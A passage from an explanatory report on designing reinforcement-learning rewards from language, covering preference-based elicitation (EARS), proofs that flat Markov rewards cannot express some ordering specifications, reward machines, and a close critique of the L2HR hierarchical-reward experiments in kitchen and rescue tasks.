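If the judge then prefers 3 units of illness and 10 of restrictions to 2 units of illness and 90 of restrictions, then a < 80b. The two answers put the exchange rate, a/b, between 40 and 80. A useful next question would be one whose answer depends on whether the rate is, say, 50 or 70. To find such a question, EARS draws many pairs and asks about the one on which the remaining candidate rewards differ most.

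This calculation assumes that the judge never makes mistakes. For less reliable judges, EARS uses a standard model of preferences:

P(Φ₁ preferred to Φ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂)))

Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the lists of feature totals, and w is the list of weights. The probability is one half when the two returns are equal, and it approaches 1 as the first return increases relative to the second. EARS chooses the weights that make the observed answers most likely.

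Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS in three simulators, which model pandemic restrictions (192 steps per episode), insulin treatment of a patient with diabetes (5,760 steps) and self-driving cars on a motorway (300 steps). Each simulator has two ground-truth rewards with different priorities. The team compared EARS with direct prompting, in which a language model writes the whole reward at once. Both methods used Gemini 3.

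The descriptions came in a detailed form and a realistic form. A language model that had seen the code of the ground-truth reward wrote the detailed form, which includes exact exchange rates between some features. The realistic form resembles what a careful person might write. With EARS, a language model read the description and judged each imagined pair three times, and the majority answer was used. The scores below are Trajectory Alignment Coefficients for the detailed form, averaged over three repetitions.

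| Ground-truth reward | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for needless tightening | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, priority on health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, priority on cost and avoiding death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.21 means the reward orders about 60% of pairs correctly, and 0.84 means about 92%. EARS therefore made a large difference for the insulin reward based on health risks, but made little difference for the traffic rewards.

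With the realistic descriptions, EARS raised the score from 0.27 to 0.85 for the insulin reward based on health risks, from 0.79 to 0.89 for the one based on cost, and from 0.68 to 0.74 for the pandemic without the extra penalty. Direct prompting scored clearly higher in one setting, traffic with safe distances, with 0.27 against about zero for EARS. Neither reward would be very useful there, since even 0.27 corresponds to fewer than two pairs in three.

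The detailed description often did not improve direct prompting. For the insulin reward based on health risks, the score was 0.16 with no description of the objective and 0.21 with the detailed one, a difference well within the variation between repetitions. For the pandemic with the extra penalty, both scores were slightly below zero. The detailed description did help with simpler rewards, raising the score from −0.20 to 0.84 for the insulin reward based on cost and from 0.67 to 1.00 for traffic speed.

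The detailed descriptions also left out some important numbers. The pandemic description specifies a penalty when the government tightens restrictions while infections are "negligible or very low". In the ground-truth reward, this penalty applies when fewer than 0.5% of the population are infected, critically ill or dead. A single tightening with no infections is penalized 10 points, as much as 100 steps at the strictest level. A language model that guesses the wrong threshold could rank many runs incorrectly, even though the description gives the other trade-offs exactly. This may explain part of the low score, and a longer description would not have helped unless it included the threshold.

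The judge's knowledge also matters. With 2,000 answers, EARS scored 0.73 for the same pandemic reward when the preferences came from the ground-truth reward with some random errors, compared with 0.32 when a language model judged from the detailed description. The 0.73 is somewhat inflated because of how the team judged imagined trajectories. They had to translate the ground-truth reward into feature totals, and they fitted this translation to the same 500 runs they later used to calculate the scores. The results with a language model as judge don't have this problem.

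The results depended heavily on the choice of features. When the team skipped the conversation and drew imagined trajectories from the simulator's raw variables, the score for this pandemic reward fell from 0.73 to −0.42. The simulator has 312 such variables, and many of the resulting questions were about quantities unrelated to the objective.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on the rewards, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. The scores therefore do not show whether agents could learn from the rewards or would find loopholes in them. No people judged the imagined trajectories either. A person might struggle to compare two kitchen runs described only as totals, especially if one is impossible, such as a run in which the robot delivers four items in fewer steps than it needs to cross the room.

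EARS also calculates every feature from a single step, so it shares a limitation with the flat kitchen rewards. Preferences can set the weight of a feature for closeness to the stool, but they cannot make that weight apply only when the robot is empty-handed and going to fetch an egg.

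## What a flat reward cannot express

EARS and flat kitchen rewards share a limit that even a skilled designer cannot remove. Qian and colleagues prove that no flat reward can express certain specifications. They instead propose a subtask-level reward, which has two parts.

### A reward for choosing and a reward for doing

Each of the kitchen's subtasks is an option. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines an option by the states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and the probability that it ends in each state. "Fetch an egg" can start when the robot's hands are empty and an egg is on the table. Its policy takes the robot to the egg, and the option ends when the robot is holding one.

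A robot with options needs two policies. The high-level policy π_H(o | o⁻, s) chooses the next option o, given the previous option o⁻ and the state s. The low-level policy π_L(a | s, o) chooses each action a while option o runs.

Qian and colleagues give each policy its own reward:

- r_H(o⁻, s, o) is the high-level reward for running option o to its end, starting in state s after option o⁻.
- r_L(s, o, a) is the low-level reward for taking action a in state s during option o.

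Each reward combines a part that gets the task done with a part that the designer writes to express the behaviour specification, marked here with a tilde:

r_H(o⁻, s, o) = r_opt(s, o) + r̃_H(o⁻, s, o)

r_L(s, o, a) = r_p(s, o, a) + r̃_L(s, o, a)

The term r_opt is the task reward the robot can expect to collect between the start and end of the option. The term r_p rewards progress on the current subtask, for example by giving ten points for picking up the right item.

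The team published example rewards that a language model wrote for the kitchen. The high-level reward gives 8 points for fetching an egg after placing an apple, or an apple after placing an egg. It subtracts 2 for fetching the same kind again while the other kind is still on the table. Suppose the robot has just placed an apple, and the nearest apple and the nearest egg are both 20 steps away. Without discounting, r_opt is −2 for either trip, so r_H is 6 for fetching the egg and −4 for fetching the apple. The low-level reward subtracts 2 points for every step within 1.5 metres of the stool, but only during "fetch an egg" and "place an egg".

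The Hierarchical Reward Design problem is the earlier reward design problem with a set of options O and a pair of rewards:

P = ⟨M, O, 𝓡_H × 𝓡_L, A, F⟩

The learning algorithm A now returns two policies, and the designer looks for the pair of rewards that maximizes their fitness F. In the version that starts from language, the designer also receives the task reward, the subtask-completion reward r_p and the behaviour specification in words, and writes only r̃_H and r̃_L.

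A designer can also use a flat reward in this scheme by adding it to r_p at every step and adding its total over each option to r_opt. Every flat reward is therefore a special case of a two-part reward.

### Two histories that end in the same state

Suppose one apple and one egg are in the sink, the other apple and egg are on the table, and the robot has just put something down. It may have delivered the apple first or the egg first. The thirty numbers in the state record where every item is, but not when it got there. The exact positions in the sink could reveal the order if the first item always landed in the same spot, but the proof only needs the two histories to sometimes end in the same state, called s*.

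Let V(apple) be the highest return from s* onwards for a robot that fetches the apple next, and V(egg) the highest return for one that fetches the egg. A flat reward depends only on the current state and action, so neither value depends on what happened before s*. The alternation order requires:

- after apple, then egg: V(apple) > V(egg)
- after egg, then apple: V(egg) > V(apple)

No flat reward can satisfy both. The high-level reward r̃_H can, because the designer can set its value according to the previous option, which is "place an egg" in the first case and "place an apple" in the second.

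One of the flat rewards that the language model wrote has no record of which item came last, so it treats the last item as an apple whenever the sink contains one. At s*, this is right for one history and wrong for the other. The code also doesn't check which item the robot picks up. It gives 5 points for any attempt to pick something up at the start of the episode, so a robot could earn more by repeating that action than by clearing the table.

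The argument about the stool is similar. The state includes whether the robot is holding an egg, so a flat reward can penalise closeness to the stool on the way to the sink. On the way to the table, the robot's hands are empty whether it is going for an egg or an apple. Moving ahead at 1.4 metres from the stool breaks the order only if it is going for an egg. The state and action are the same in both cases, so a flat reward must penalise both or neither. The low-level reward also depends on the current option, so it can subtract a point during "fetch an egg" and nothing during "fetch an apple".

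### How a flat reward can still train an obedient robot

These proofs rule out a flat reward that is right for every history. But a robot that always delivers items in the same order never encounters both histories, so a designer can use a flat reward that is right for the one it does encounter.

Suppose a flat reward penalises the robot for picking up an egg when the sink holds equal numbers of apples and eggs, and for picking up an apple when the sink holds one more apple than eggs. The best policy then delivers apple, egg, apple, egg. It follows the alternating order in every episode that starts with all four items on the table.

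The designer can now also tell from the contents of the sink where an empty-handed robot is going. If the sink holds one more apple than eggs, the robot is going for an egg. The designer can therefore penalise closeness to the stool whenever the robot is going for an egg or holding one, without affecting the apple trips. In principle, one flat reward like this can train a robot that follows both orders perfectly, although the expert-written flat rewards that Qian and colleagues tested never reached the maximum score for alternation.

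The same approach works in Rescue World, where the robot should deliver all supplies of one kind before switching to the other. A flat reward can penalise picking up medical supplies while any food remains.

A fixed order rules out starting with an egg, which the person would accept and which may sometimes be quicker. It also fails if someone else starts the job. If a person delivers an egg and then an apple, the robot fetches the second apple next and breaks the order.

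Whether a flat reward is enough therefore depends on whether the designer wants just any one acceptable policy or wants to allow all of them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this distinction in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, so it has the same limit as a flat reward. They consider tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

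One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others. In a smaller example with two states and two actions, the agent must take a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

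The kitchen has the same structure. Let a flat reward give p₁ points for the beginning apple–egg and p₂ for egg–apple, then q₁ for the ending apple–egg and q₂ for egg–apple. If every run passes through s* and there is no discounting, the totals are:

| Run | Follows the order? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| apple, egg, apple, egg | yes | p₁ + q₁ |
| egg, apple, egg, apple | yes | p₂ + q₂ |
| apple, egg, egg, apple | no | p₁ + q₂ |
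| egg, apple, apple, egg | no | p₂ + q₁ |

The two obedient runs have the same combined reward as the two disobedient ones, so they can't both earn more than either disobedient run. Discounting changes the totals but not the conclusion, because whichever ending is worth more after one beginning is also worth more after the other.

Abel and colleagues tested how often such cases arise by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists, but it requires a finite environment and, for this kind of task, a full list of the acceptable policies.

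These results are counterexamples and a test for individual cases. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives general conditions for when a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, attitudes to risk, or conditions on what is possible.

### Adding memory to the state

These proofs all assume a fixed description of the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. This reward depends on history if the state records only current requests and deliveries, but if the designer adds every unserved request to the state, the reward depends only on the current state and action.

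Adding one entry to the kitchen's state, for the kind of item the robot placed last, is enough to make the two histories end in different states. An ordinary flat reward can then express the alternation order for both.

Qian and colleagues use this remedy themselves. In their high-level decision model, each state pairs the previous option with the state of the kitchen. At the low level, each option has an ordinary reward on states and actions. The two-part reward is therefore more expressive than a flat reward on the original thirty numbers, but no more expressive than a flat reward on a state that includes the previous and current options.

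In the experiments, only the two-part reward receives the previous option. The environment's code stores that option in a variable but doesn't pass it to the flat reward function, and the prompt forbids the language model from storing anything between calls. If the two-part reward produces better adherence, the cause could be the extra information or the division into two parts. The team did not include a third group with flat rewards that receive the previous and current options, which would separate these explanations.

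The current option is an unusual thing to add to a state because it records the robot's plan rather than a fact about the kitchen. The designer could express the stool order without it by instead adding a count of the steps the robot has spent too close to the stool since it last put something down. If the robot picks up an egg, it loses a point for each of those steps, and if it picks up an apple, it loses nothing. The totals are the same as with the option-based penalty. However, the penalty may come as many as thirty steps after the mistake, which makes it harder for the robot to learn what it did wrong.

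Remembering only the previous option isn't always enough either. Suppose a kitchen has three apples and three eggs, and a robot must never deliver more than two items of one kind in a row while the other kind remains. The robot may fetch another apple after delivering apple, egg, apple, but not after egg, apple, apple. In both cases, the sink has the same contents and the previous option is "place an apple". The two-part reward must therefore give the same number for fetching another apple in both cases, so the proof against flat rewards also applies to it.

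In practice, the choice between options and flat rewards depends on which form people and language models can write correctly. Options have an advantage when a person already thinks in subtasks. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) argues that history-dependent tasks may be more common in practice than Markovian ones, partly because people naturally describe tasks as a series of subtasks or milestones. With options, the designer can specify the alternation order by comparing two labels, "place an apple" and "fetch an egg", rather than working out from the coordinates in raw states which item the robot is picking up. In the team's salad-making game, a flat reward could have expressed the required chopping order, but only one of the language model's flat candidates did.

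But someone has to define the options first, and dividing a task can make the result worse. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office. If the robot learns "get coffee" as a separate option, with a reward for finishing quickly, it goes to the nearest coffee machine, even when using another would make the whole trip shorter. A kitchen robot could likewise take the nearest egg, ignoring the route from there to the sink.

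### Reward machines

A reward machine gives the designer a more general way to add memory. It is a finite automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them, that runs alongside the environment. A labelling function identifies which relevant events have just occurred. The machine then updates its state and gives a reward that depends on its previous state and those events.

In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the robot gets coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, it earns one point and the episode ends. If it steps on a decoration at any time, the episode ends with no reward.

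The alternation order needs a machine with three states, "nothing placed", "apple last" and "egg last":

- When the robot puts an apple in the sink, the machine moves to "apple last", and when it puts an egg there, the machine moves to "egg last".
- In "apple last", the robot loses 5 points if it picks up an apple while an egg is on the table.
- In "egg last", it loses 5 points if it picks up an egg while an apple is on the table.
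- Nothing else changes the reward.

At s*, the machine is in "egg last" after one history and "apple last" after the other, so the penalties differ as they should. The robot's policy must also take the machine's state as an input. The reward is then Markov over pairs of environment state and machine state, so standard learning algorithms work.

A machine with a single state can represent any Markov reward, and the designer can give it more memory by adding states. The order about two items in a row needs five states: nothing placed, one apple, two apples, one egg and two eggs. No finite machine can keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has passed the stool, but a step limit on the episode also limits the count.

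Because the agent has access to the machine's rules, it can learn more from each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues have it calculate what reward the same step would have earned in every other machine state. When the kitchen robot picks up an egg with an apple still on the table, it can learn that this is fine in "apple last" but loses 5 points in "egg last", even though it was in only one of those states.

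Qian and colleagues give two reasons for treating reward machines as a different line of work. The first is that research on reward machines mainly aims to make agents learn faster, while Hierarchical Reward Design aims to make them follow a person's specification. This describes the emphasis fairly, but Toro Icarte and colleagues also present reward machines as a way to specify rewards, including safety constraints such as the one about decorations.

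Second, Qian and colleagues describe reward machines as relying on temporal logic, while their own rewards follow the structure of options. But the rules in a reward machine use ordinary logical conditions on current events, such as "at the office and not on a decoration", and its states supply the memory. A designer can translate temporal logic into a reward machine but doesn't have to start from it.

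They also concede that researchers still need to investigate how easily people can specify reward machines. Their experiments therefore provide no evidence that a two-part reward is easier to write than a reward machine.

Other researchers have started to test this with language models. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write the machine and the code for its labelling function from a task description and an image. A second model reviews each draft, and a person can approve or correct it. On three long grid tasks with keys and locked doors, agents with these machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while the baseline agents made no progress. Each result is an average over three training runs.

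The labelling function is a weak point because the machine depends on it to report events correctly. If the function misses an egg going into the sink, the alternation machine stays in "apple last" and penalises the robot for correctly fetching an apple next. Labelling functions also often need a simulator's internal data, which a real kitchen doesn't provide. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a vision-language model to detect events in images. Because this model makes mistakes, the system assigns a probability to each possible machine state instead of assuming one. In all three test domains, it completed tasks more often than other methods that derive rewards from vision-language models.

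Both projects measured rewards or task success, but neither tested whether a language model can write a machine that encodes an instruction about how to do the task, such as staying away from the stool with an egg.

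## Flat and subtask-level rewards compared: the L2HR experiments

Qian and colleagues tested whether a language model can turn instructions about how to do a task into rewards. In their algorithm, L2HR (Language to Hierarchical Rewards), a language model writes both parts of a subtask-level reward. They compared the resulting agents with agents trained on flat rewards from the same language model. The agents trained on subtask-level rewards followed the instructions much more closely. However, the size of the advantage depends on which candidates one counts, and the flat rewards had the harder task.

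### How L2HR works

L2HR's prompt for the language model has five parts:

- a description of the task, including the rough size of the task reward
- excerpts from the environment's code that define the states and actions
- an explanation of the options and actions
- the behaviour specification
- coding rules, such as a ban on storing anything between calls, and advice on scale

The language model must be given the size of the task reward because a much smaller behaviour reward would hardly affect what the agent learns, and a much larger one could make training unstable.

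L2HR then works through two stages, the low level first:

1. The language model writes eight candidates for the low-level reward r̃_L.
2. Software discards any candidate that doesn't compile or that uses variables it won't have access to.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a low-level policy on each remaining candidate plus the subtask-completion reward r_p.
4. L2HR keeps the policies whose total r_p is above a threshold, which means that they complete their subtasks reliably.
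5. The language model writes eight candidates for the high-level reward r̃_H, and the software checks them in the same way.
6. L2HR assigns one of the kept low-level policies to each remaining candidate and trains a high-level policy on that candidate plus the task reward.
7. L2HR returns every pair of policies whose total task reward is above a second threshold.

Both thresholds measure task completion, and no step checks whether the robot followed the human's specifications, so a robot that clears the table but ignores both orders passes. L2HR therefore depends on the language model getting the reward right on the first attempt. Eureka and similar systems have the model revise its rewards after training, but Qian and colleagues left this step out because at least one candidate in each batch passed the code check.

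Training the low level first also avoids a known problem. If both levels learn at once, the low-level policy keeps changing, so the result of choosing "fetch an egg" changes too, and the high-level policy has to learn from outdated experience. Singh, Bhattacharyya and Namboodiri (2024) describe this problem in *LGR2*, their work on language-guided rewards for agents with two levels. Qian and colleagues write that they know of only one earlier work that generates rewards from language for such agents, so they seem to have missed *LGR2*, though its aim was to speed up learning rather than to make agents follow orders about how to do a task.

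### Three tasks and five orders

In Rescue World, a robot collects and delivers food and medical supplies on a grid. It earns 30 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The task takes eight subtasks of up to about ten steps each. One instruction is to deliver all supplies of one kind before switching to the other, and another is to stay out of danger zones while carrying supplies.

The apple-and-egg task in iTHOR has the two orders described earlier: alternate between the kinds, and keep away from the stool during egg subtasks.

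The salad game, which Qian and colleagues call "Kitchen", is a one-player version of Overcooked, a cooking simulator. The robot has to chop a tomato, an onion and a lettuce, combine them and put the salad on a plate. It earns 1 point for the salad and loses 0.01 per step. The only instruction is to chop the tomato first, then the onion, then the lettuce. The game comes with fixed programs that carry out each subtask, so L2HR skips its low-level stage here. Because the reward comes so late, the team also gave the agents demonstrations of the task, which didn't favour any chopping order.

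The language model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. It wrote 24 candidate rewards for each task and kind of reward, eight in each of three repeats. Agents with flat rewards went through the same two-level training as agents with subtask-level rewards, so both groups chose among the same options. Only the subtask-level rewards could depend on the current and previous options.

Five control runs per task used only the task and subtask-completion rewards. Qian and colleagues scored all the agents with a handcrafted ground-truth reward for each order.

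### Code errors and unfinished tasks

Flat rewards failed the code check substantially more often than subtask-level rewards in all three tasks. In one example from an earlier version of Qian and colleagues' paper, the language model tried to look up the last delivery in Rescue World, which a flat reward has no access to, using nonexistent variables such as `last_delivered_type`.

In the salad game, the state contains enough information to identify the ingredient being chopped, but it is hard to use. A subtask-level reward can check whether the current option is "chop onion". A flat reward must derive the ingredient from the robot's position and direction and a set of grids that show where each object is. The published example swaps the horizontal and vertical coordinates, so when the robot acts on the square above it, the code checks the square to its left.

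Code that passes the check can also be useless. The published flat reward for Rescue World sets the type of the last delivery to −1, with a comment that the value is "to be inferred from context". No supply has type −1, so the robot never receives the bonus for fetching the same kind again. The code runs and the robot can learn the task, but the order has no effect on its training.

In all three tasks, among the candidates that passed the check, a larger share of subtask-level rewards than flat rewards again trained agents that completed the task. Flat rewards did notably badly in iTHOR. Many gave points for the wrong pickups because their code used what lay on the table or in the sink to infer which item the robot was picking up, instead of calculating which item was nearest.

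### Adherence among agents that completed the task

Qian and colleagues call a policy expert-level if it earns the highest possible score on every order for its task. In Rescue World, 69.23% of the policies trained on subtask-level rewards were expert-level, compared with 12.50% of those trained on flat rewards. The figures were 62.50% and 0% in iTHOR, and 92.86% and 10.00% in the salad game. No policy in the control group was expert-level.

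The average scores for each order show where the differences came from:

| Order | Best possible | Task reward only | Flat | Subtask-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind first (Rescue World) | 20 | 11.22 | 9.38 | 16.65 |
| Avoid danger zones (Rescue World) | 0 | −16.46 | −2.62 | −0.69 |
| Alternate (iTHOR) | 15 | 4.10 | 7.67 | 14.19 |
| Avoid the stool (iTHOR) | 0 | −23.38 | −35.20 | −3.75 |
| Chopping order (salad game) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

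Flat rewards had their best result on the danger-zone instruction, where 62.50% of their policies had a perfect score, compared with 76.92% for subtask-level rewards. This instruction applies only while the robot is carrying something, and the state includes that information, so a flat reward can express the instruction in a few lines of code.

The flat rewards did not help with "one kind first". Their average score was slightly below that of the control group, where one run in five followed the order by accident. This is consistent with the published example, in which the bonus was useless, but the scores vary too much to show that the flat rewards made things worse.

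The chopping-order results separate two reasons why subtask-level rewards did better than flat ones. In Rescue World and iTHOR, a flat reward has no access to the last delivery, so even a perfectly programmed one couldn't give the right value for every history. In the salad game, a flat reward has all the information it needs, but only one flat candidate led to the right chopping order, so the advantage there came from the simpler code of subtask-level rewards.

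Agents in the salad game are also unlikely to follow the required order by accident. Subtracting from the published totals shows that agents that ignored the order earned a task reward of 0.75, while those that followed it perfectly earned 0.70. With a penalty of 0.01 points per step, following the order takes about five extra steps, so an agent trained on the task reward alone learns to avoid it.

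### Worse than no instruction

In iTHOR, the flat rewards included the order to keep away from the stool, but agents trained on them scored −35.20 on it, compared with −23.38 for agents with no behaviour reward. The environment subtracts one point for each step within 1.5 metres of the stool during an egg subtask, so the agents trained on flat rewards spent about twelve more steps per episode too close to it.

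Qian and colleagues say these agents didn't avoid the stool because the generated code applied the penalty only when the robot picked up or put down an item. That would explain why they came about as close to the stool as the control group, but not why they came closer. They also took about eight more steps, at 0.1 points each, based on average task rewards (calculated by subtraction) of 30.8 for the flat group and 31.6 for the control group. Misdirected bonuses for pickups may have made the robots linger near the table, where the stool stands, but the team doesn't test this. The flat scores also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 12.4, so chance may account for part of the gap.

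The published flat reward for iTHOR applies its penalty more widely, subtracting 2 points for every step near the stool until both eggs are in the sink. This should keep a robot away from the stool. But the same code also gives a bonus for pickup attempts, which may stop a robot from ever clearing the table, and the averages exclude robots that don't finish.

This exclusion could distort the results for flat rewards more generally. The averages leave out flat rewards that encourage the wrong pickups strongly enough to stop the robot from finishing, but include those whose behaviour terms have almost no effect, because the robot can still finish. The remaining flat rewards may therefore be the ones that influence behaviour least, which would make their low adherence unsurprising.

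### Ratings by people

Qian and colleagues recruited 40 participants to give blind ratings of videos from Rescue World and the salad game, and kept the 30 who correctly answered the attention checks about the orders. One check asked whether, according to the order, the robot could safely go through danger zones while delivering food. For Rescue World, each participant saw three videos of agents trained on flat rewards and three of agents trained on subtask-level rewards. For the salad game, each participant saw two of each.

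| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Flat | Subtask-level |
|---|---|---|
| One kind first (persistence) | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

The differences in the table were statistically significant. Every participant rated both kinds of agent, so the team could compare each person's two averages, which removes the effect of some people rating higher than others. Ratings for the danger-zone order were similar for both kinds of agent, as the ground-truth scores would suggest. People therefore didn't simply prefer the agents trained on subtask-level rewards for a reason unrelated to the orders, such as smoother movement.

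Qian and colleagues also counted the policies that received a perfect rating from everyone who saw them:

| Perfect ratings | Flat | Subtask-level |
|---|---|---|
| One kind first | 12.50% | 76.92% |
| Avoid danger zones | 50.00% | 61.54% |
| Rescue World overall | 12.50% | 53.85% |
| Chopping order | 10.00% | 71.43% |

Only a few people rated each agent. In Rescue World, fifteen participants with three videos each gave at most 45 ratings for the subtask-level agents. The percentages imply 13 such agents, so each had about three or four raters. In the salad game, the average was about two. A single strict rater could therefore keep an agent out of the count of those that everyone rated perfect. This may be why 92.86% of the subtask-level agents in the salad game had a perfect ground-truth score but only 71.43% had perfect ratings.

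The participants gave no ratings for the apple-and-egg robot, whose distance from the stool would have been hard to judge by eye.

### Expert-written rewards of both kinds

Qian and colleagues also trained agents on rewards that experts wrote by hand in both forms. With these results, one can compare the writer and the form separately. The table gives the share of policies with a perfect score on every order:

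| Task | Expert, flat | Expert, subtask-level | Language model, flat | Language model, subtask-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 80% | 12.50% | 69.23% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 100% | 0% | 62.50% |
| Salad game | 100% | 100% | 10.00% | 92.86% |

In Rescue World and iTHOR, the language model's subtask-level rewards did better than the experts' flat ones. But when the experts could use subtasks too, they did better than the language model. The language model's advantage therefore came from the form of its rewards, and isn't evidence that it designs rewards better than a person.

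In the salad game, flat rewards written by experts succeeded every time, while those written by the language model succeeded one time in ten. The language model's subtask-level rewards did nearly as well as the experts' rewards.

The experts' 80% in Rescue World also shows how much training depends on luck. The average danger-zone score was −1.00 with a standard deviation of 2.24, which is consistent with five runs in which four policies scored perfectly and one lost 5 points. A good reward may therefore fail in one run out of five. With so few runs, the language model's 69.23% is not clearly lower than the experts' 80%. Each of its candidate rewards was apparently trained only once, so some that fell short may have been good rewards with an unlucky run.

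A flat reward that sets a fixed order for the deliveries can still train a robot to follow the specification, so flat rewards can do better than the 0% that the experts' versions achieved.

Perfect scores on both orders also hide a trade-off in iTHOR. Robots trained on the experts' flat rewards never came too close to the stool on an egg trip, while a quarter of those trained on the language model's subtask-level rewards did. That quarter spent about 15 steps too close on average, since −3.75 divided by a quarter is −15. Someone who cares mainly about keeping away from the stool and doesn't mind longer apple trips would be better off with the experts' flat reward, even though its headline figure is 0%.

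### Counting all 24 candidates

The percentages for language-derived rewards cover only candidates whose agents completed the task, but a user who runs L2HR also spends compute on the candidates that fail. Some of the counts can be calculated from the published percentages. The subtask-level figures for Rescue World are all multiples of one thirteenth, so the number of candidates that completed the task must be a multiple of 13. Since there were only 24 candidates, that number was 13, and nine of those had perfect scores.

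The last column below uses all 24 candidates as the denominator. Its figures were calculated for this report and do not appear in the paper. They assume one trained agent per high-level candidate, as the algorithm specifies.

| Task and reward | Completed the task | Perfect on every order | Share of completers | Share of all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World, subtask-level | 13 | 9 | 69% | 38% |
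| Rescue World, flat | 8 or 16 | 1 or 2 | 13% | 4% or 8% |
| iTHOR, subtask-level | 8, 16 or 24 | 5, 10 or 15 | 63% | 21%, 42% or 63% |
| iTHOR, flat | – | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Salad game, subtask-level | 14 | 13 | 93% | 54% |
| Salad game, flat | 10 | 1 | 10% | 4% |

Joint adherence counts unfinished tasks as failures, so it is much lower than the headline figures. In Rescue World, nearly half of the subtask-level candidates did not lead to a finished task, and only about three in eight led to an agent that finished the task and followed both orders.

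The advantage over flat rewards remains. If the candidates were independent trials, a gap as large as 9 to 2 would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and a gap of 13 to 1 less than 0.1% of the time. The evidence from iTHOR is weaker if the true count is 5 to 0, which would arise by chance about 5% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the certainty because the candidates aren't fully independent: several high-level policies can share one low-level policy.

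A low yield need not be a serious problem for a user, because with a 38% success rate, a batch of eight would contain at least one fully obedient agent about 98% of the time. But L2HR returns every agent that completes the task, and in Rescue World four of these 13 agents broke an order. To find an obedient one, someone has to watch the agents or write a test for each order, as with the other methods for generating rewards.

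### Help that only one group had

Qian and colleagues used the same environment code and almost the same prompts for both kinds of reward. The subtask-level rewards still had several advantages besides the extra information about past and current options.

The prompts divided the specification in advance. For Rescue World and iTHOR, the high-level prompt contained only the order about which item to fetch, the low-level prompt only the order about where to go, and the flat prompt both orders in one paragraph. A person asking for help in the kitchen would probably give both orders at once, and L2HR has no step that separates them. A language model could probably separate simple orders like these, but the team didn't test this. Dividing the orders in advance can't explain the result in the salad game, which has only one order.

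Some instructions fit neither the high-level nor the low-level reward. Suppose a robot must keep away from the salad bowl on the trip right after it has carried raw meat. Only the high-level reward can take the previous subtask into account, and only the low-level reward can take the route into account. Neither can express this instruction unless the state records in some other way that the robot carried meat.

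In two of the three tasks, the flat group was also asked for something impossible, because its prompts included an order about a last delivery that its rewards could neither detect nor store. Some of the code errors follow directly from this. In iTHOR, the prompt may have made them more likely, because it said the reward could use only attributes of the environment's code, and the excerpt from that code included `prev_option`, which the flat reward function didn't receive. In practice, a designer who knew the limits of a flat reward would ask only for the stool order, or add the last delivery to the state.

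L2HR's two stages give it another advantage. Suppose the language model has a 70% chance of writing a workable reward for choosing subtasks, and the same chance for carrying them out. A flat function has to get both right, which happens 49% of the time if the two are independent. L2HR discards the failed low-level policies and trains every high-level candidate with one that works, so about 70% of those candidates can succeed. This benefit of dividing the reward comes from selecting working policies, not from what the reward can express. It doesn't arise in the salad game, where the low-level programs were fixed, yet the gap between L2HR and the flat reward was just as wide there.

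Both groups had help that an ordinary user might not be able to give. Because alternation in iTHOR is sensitive to the scale of its reward, the team added to the prompt that a subtask can take up to 30 steps, and that the reward for alternation should far outweigh the step penalties but stay below the task reward. The code excerpt also included settings from the ground-truth reward, such as the 1.5-metre radius, the one-point penalty and the five-point reward for alternating. The radius also appears in the order itself. These hints may have raised the scores of both kinds of reward, but they don't favour either kind.

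A newer language model might also change the results. If it programmed better, it would probably make fewer mistakes with coordinates, so the gap in the salad game could shrink. The gap for "one kind first" and alternation should last longer, because a flat reward still wouldn't receive information about the last delivery. A more capable model might get around this by fixing the order of deliveries.

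### Where the subtasks come from

In all three tasks, the researchers gave L2HR its options, and these options happened to match the orders. The orders treated apples and eggs differently, and there were separate options for each. If the options had instead been "fetch the nearest item" and "place the item", the two-part reward would have lacked the same information as the flat one. The previous option would always be "place the item" when the robot chose what to fetch, so it would not show whether the robot was alternating. During a fetch, the current option would not show whether the robot was going for an egg.

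A designer who knows the orders in advance can choose options to suit them. But a household robot would probably have one set of options and receive many different orders. If someone asked it to treat ripe and unripe apples differently, the option "fetch an apple" would be too coarse, and the designer would have to split it and retrain the robot.

Researchers are trying to automate this step. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses language models to help find options. Qian and colleagues call option discovery a core challenge and suggest tackling it together with reward design. For an agent to follow human specifications closely, the discovered options would have to reflect the distinctions people make in their instructions, and options that help an agent finish a task quickly may not do that.

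### Replication

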